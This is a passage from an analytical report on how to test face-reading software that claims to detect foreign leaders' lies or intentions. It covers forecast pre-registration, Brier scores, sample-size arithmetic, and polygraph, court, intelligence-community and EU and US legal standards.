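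American agencies had trouble deciding what counts as a lie even after decades of using the polygraph, a lie detector that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reported that no agency using polygraph screening had clear and stable agreement on how to judge the answers. Employees could believe they were lying when their answers were factually true. Without a settled definition of a lie, an agency cannot measure how many lies its tests detect.

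Developers should also say whether they claim to detect a plan or to predict an act, since a plan is much harder to confirm. A program might predict invasions well without detecting any plan, for instance by picking up a leader's strain as a crisis worsens.

The program's forecasts should be recorded before the events they predict. Suimon and Isami knew when the Bank of Japan had changed its policy before they examined Kuroda's face, and Meng chose images of Trump after the tariff announcement. An evaluator should agree on a list of appearances in advance and collect a probability for every one, including those after which nothing happens. An agency that wants to keep its forecasts secret can publish a hash of the file, a short code that a computer calculates from its contents. When the agency later releases the forecasts, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed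 them.

Recording forecasts in advance matters even more with general AI models. If a model's training data includes news of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its "forecast" from film of Putin that January would be worthless. Hiding his name wouldn't help, because the model would probably recognise him. Evaluators should test such models on events that happen after their training data ends.

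### New leaders and simple rivals

Lie-detection programs have often done well on speakers in their training data and poorly on others. Developers should therefore keep some leaders and some settings entirely out of that data, so that a program trained on press conferences, for example, is tested on summits and parliamentary speeches. They should also put all the footage from one crisis in either the training set or the test set, because a program can otherwise score well by recognizing how that month's broadcasts looked.

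Testers should then compare the program with three methods that take little effort to run. The first forecasts the base rate every time. The second is a language model given only the transcript. The third is the same video program run on footage with the leader cut out, leaving only the desk, the flags and the wall.

To measure the program's incremental validity, or how much it adds to other evidence, an evaluator could ask analysts to forecast what a leader will do, using speeches, satellite photographs and intercepted messages. The analysts would write down a probability, see the program's score, and then write down a second probability. The evaluator would compare both with what happened. Some analysts should unknowingly receive a score from a different, randomly chosen appearance. If their second forecasts improve as much as those of analysts who saw the real score, the benefit comes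 from thinking about the question twice.

### Scoring the probabilities

A program that reports "20 per cent" is well calibrated if the event follows about one time in five when it gives that number. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards calibration and also the ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

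N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given in each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table gives an invented example in which analysts forecast whether four governments will mobilise within 30 days.

| Government | Mobilised? | Forecast without the face score | Squared error | Forecast with the face score | Squared error |
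|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| B | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.055 | | 0.068 |

The face score made the forecasts worse on average because its false alarm about government C was so large. A developer could still truthfully advertise that the score improved two of the four forecasts and worsened only one.

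Low Brier scores are easy to get when the event is rare. If attacks follow 2 per cent of reassuring statements, someone who always says "2 per cent" scores 0.0196. The 75 per cent accurate detector from the earlier example, with its results correctly converted into probabilities, scores 0.0191, which is less than 3 per cent better. An official who mistook a flag for a 75 per cent chance of attack, and no flag for a 25 per cent chance, would score 0.1875. That is almost ten times the score from ignoring the detector, so the test has to cover the probabilities that officials actually use as well as the program's raw output.

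### Deliberate deception and outside review

A leader who plans a surprise attack will try to fool the program, so evaluators should try too. They could pay actors, retired politicians and experienced negotiators to mislead it, let them practise while watching its scores, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The polygraph review found a realistic possibility that people could beat the test with countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Practising on a face-reading program would be easier, because anyone with a copy and a webcam could do it in private.

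Evaluators should also test the program on altered copies of the same film, some only compressed or cropped and others with a swapped face or changes too small for people to see. A good program would keep its forecast steady through harmless changes and give no forecast when the footage was unreliable. Selective editing is harder to test for, but evaluators could cut several five-minute extracts from a complete recording of a meeting and compare the forecasts.

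All these tests should be run by people with no stake in the result, which excludes both the company that sells the program and the agency that bought it. Secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing everything, but reviewers with security clearance could come from a different agency. GAO found the problems in the airport study only because it could examine the underlying data.

### How many lies one leader would have to tell

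Suppose a developer claims that a program catches 75 per cent of a president's lies. If it catches 15 of 20 confirmed lies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent, which only just excludes 50. If it catches 12 of 16, the interval starts at 48 per cent. The developer therefore needs about 20 independent lies to show even that the program catches more than half.

In practice, 20 lies would often be too few. A program with a true sensitivity of 75 per cent would catch 15 or more of them only about 62 per cent of the time, and would otherwise fail the test by chance. With 30 lies, the test would have about an 80 per cent chance of showing that the program catches more than half. Measuring the program's sensitivity to within ten percentage points would take about 72 lies.

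Few presidents have left 20 confirmed, independent lies on film. A leader who denies the same invasion plan 20 times in a month has mostly repeated one lie, in one mood and under one set of pressures. Suppose 20 lies come from four crises, five from each, and the program's results within a crisis have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then provides about as much information as 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7, independent lies.

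The evaluator also needs statements confirmed to be true, since a program that flagged every statement would catch every lie. Even if a program raised no false alarms in 60 honest statements, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. If attacks followed 20 of 1,000 statements, that rate would produce about 59 false alarms among the other 980.

Pooling leaders would make it easier to collect enough cases. Twenty leaders with one confirmed lie each would also provide 20 cases, and these would be more independent than 20 lies by one person. But the pooled detection rate applies to a particular leader only if leaders show similar signs when they lie. If the program detected 95 per cent of lies by half the leaders and 55 per cent of lies by the rest, the average would be 75 per cent, which is 20 points off for every leader. In studies of Kuroda and Draghi, the two seemed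 to show different expressions before policy changes, which is some reason to doubt that leaders' signs are similar.

A compromise called partial pooling gives more weight to a leader's own record as it grows. Suppose that the program's estimated sensitivity for other leaders is 75 per cent, and that the variation among them makes this estimate worth 12 observations, or 9 lies caught out of 12. The program then catches all four confirmed lies of a new president. His sensitivity estimate would be 100 per cent from his own record alone, but the combined estimate is (4 + 9)/(4 + 12), or 81 per cent. This is sensible if the new president resembles the leaders in the pool. He may not, because historians can confirm lies mainly where governments have opened their archives or fallen from power, and a leader whose lies never came to light may have been a better liar.

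The most practical first test of the software would use decisions that leaders make often, such as setting interest rates and voting at the United Nations. The software would have to pass again on military decisions before anyone used it for those, but if it failed on the more frequent decisions, testers would not have to wait years for wars to test it on.

### Standards from polygraphs, courts and intelligence agencies

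Three American standards already cover similar problems, though none was written for software that reads leaders.

The National Research Council's polygraph review is the closest. It called the evidence on accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak".

The National Research Council reached that view of the polygraph even though it has large advantages over film: an examiner can attach sensors, repeat a question and confront the person with the result. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the polygraph worked better in investigations of a specific event than in screening employees, among whom major security violations were extremely rare. By this standard, a face-reading system should address a specific question, such as whether a general has received orders to move, and its developers should test it on people who are trying to beat it. General monitoring of leaders for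 "deception" would resemble the screening that the review rejected.

American federal courts use the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. A judge considers whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The evidence must also be relevant to the question the court must decide. The court gave the example of the phases of the moon, which can help to show whether a night was dark but not whether someone behaved irrationally because the moon was full. Similarly, a face-reading program's output might be good evidence that a minister frowned without being evidence that she planned an attack.

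Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from their own assumptions, consider alternatives and explain how uncertain they are. An analyst who followed it would report that the minister's brows came down, label anger as an inference, and mention that the minister might have been straining to hear the interpreter. The 2015 version also defines "almost no chance" as 1 to 5 per cent and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent. A flag that raised the chance of attack from 2 to about 6 per cent would therefore justify only a change from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely".

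| Standard | What it would ask of a face-reading system | How existing systems compare |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph review | Accuracy on a specific question, at realistic base rates and against countermeasures | No published test on leaders meets this |
| Daubert | A tested method with a known error rate that fits the question | Error rates exist for volunteers, not for leaders' plans |
| Directive 203 | A stated probability, with its sources, assumptions and alternatives | An analyst could comply even if the software were poor |

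Directive 203 is the easiest to satisfy because it mainly governs how analysts report a judgement. It requires accuracy, but a careful description of a useless score would meet most of its other standards. The directive would work best alongside the accuracy tests.

### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion-recognition system as one that infers people's emotions *or intentions* from biometric data, such as images of the face. A program meant to infer a leader's plans from his face would therefore meet this definition. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act's preamble refers to the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", as Global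 Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. These shortcomings closely match three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues set for facial expressions.

The EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but its ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban is narrower than the definition. Software that claimed to detect which employees planned to resign, without naming a feeling, might therefore escape the ban, even though intentions are harder to verify than emotions.

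Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk rather than banning it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that uses posture and facial movements to judge whether someone is likely to fight is emotion recognition, but software that counts how often a television presenter smiles is not. Detecting pain or fatigue does not qualify either, because these are physical states. So a program that reported that Trump looked exhausted in Shenzhen would not be an emotion-recognition system, but one that reported that he looked angry would be. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) commented on them.

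The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the main duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition will now apply from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the duty to tell people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments also banned AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but did not change the ban on inferring emotions.

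None of this restrains an intelligence service. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. Because the exclusion is limited to systems used "exclusively" for those purposes, the law still covers some uses. A ministry that analysed its counterparts' faces during talks on fishing quotas might struggle to call that national security. An investment fund in Frankfurt that used software to infer Christine Lagarde's anger could not claim the exclusion, and would apparently have to tell her it was using the software.

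The ban on emotion inference at work probably would not protect Lagarde, even though press conferences are part of her job. The Commission's draft treats software that infers the emotions of a call centre's customers as high-risk rather than banned, which suggests the ban depends on whose emotions the software infers, not just where it runs. But the draft does not discuss central bankers or heads of government.

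The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Researchers could therefore run many of the tests described above without first meeting the duties for commercial products, although data-protection law would still apply.

### American law and rules elsewhere

The United States had a rule on emotion inference in national security for less than two years. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, except for a "lawful and justified reason". It gave the example of supporting the health of government staff who had consented. The rule did not clearly forbid reading leaders' faces, because an agency could have argued that assessing a foreign president was also a justified reason, and the rule did not address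 inferring intentions directly.

The framework's testing rules might have mattered more. The framework required a warning on any intelligence report based solely on AI output. It also classed AI as high-impact when it was the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis. For high-impact uses, agencies had to test the system in realistic conditions, show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, and train staff not to rely on it too much. Reviewers who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it where practicable.

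That framework is no longer in force. It implemented National Security Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden signed in October 2024. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard methods for testing such systems within 120 days (by 3 October). Neither appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Some of the replacement rules may never be, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

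The civil-liberties group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum requires testing and validation, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But it defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". If an agency required only that a program score every video, the program could meet this definition and still be wrong about every leader.

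No publicly known Chinese, British or international rule deals specifically with software that infers foreign leaders' intentions. China's 2025 measures on face recognition concern identifying people and verifying who they are. Britain has no separate statute on emotion recognition, though its data-protection regulator warned organisations in 2022 that the technology was immature. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not require the states that join it to apply it to activities that protect national security. States that wanted to limit face reading in diplomacy would therefore need a new agreement.

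### A ban or a warning label

Some critics want to prohibit most emotion inference. In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban with exceptions for uses such as health and research. The argument for a ban in diplomacy is that an unreliable score can do harm even when everyone calls it one input among many. Others would let analysts use a reading if they labelled it clearly and gave it little weight. Matsumoto and Wilson similarly recommend that people trying to detect lies use behavioural signs only to decide what to ask next.

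The polygraph's history supports the critics' concern. The 2003 review concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for screening. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the review committee, warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other safeguards, according to CBS News. In April 2003 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, acknowledged the findings but kept the screening, which he justified as an effective component of a larger counterintelligence programme. The department continued to screen people without a specific cause until October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

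Supporters of labelling can reply that a ban would be almost impossible to verify. Leaders appear on television every day, and an agency can analyse the broadcasts on its own computers without leaving any trace that another state could inspect. A government that obeyed the ban could also lose the chance to learn whether its rivals' systems worked. Presidents would still read faces by eye, with no record of their errors. These are good reasons to allow research, but weaker reasons to show a president an untested score, because an evaluator can check forecasts that are kept within a research program.

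Guidance to give a flag "low weight" should also state that weight as a number. A flag from a detector with a proven accuracy of 75 per cent should triple an official's estimate of the odds of attack. If nobody has tested the program on leaders, there is no evidence for changing the estimate, so the official should ignore the flag. With only a "use with caution" label, the official can't tell which case applies.

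Researchers could test whether labels work by giving several hundred officials the same file on an imaginary crisis in which the evidence suggests a 2 per cent chance of attack. Some officials would also see a flag, with a label explaining that it should raise the chance to about 6 per cent. If their estimates rose to around 6 per cent, the case for labelled use would be much stronger. If they rose to 30 per cent, the label would have failed, and keeping such scores away from decision-makers would be easier to defend.
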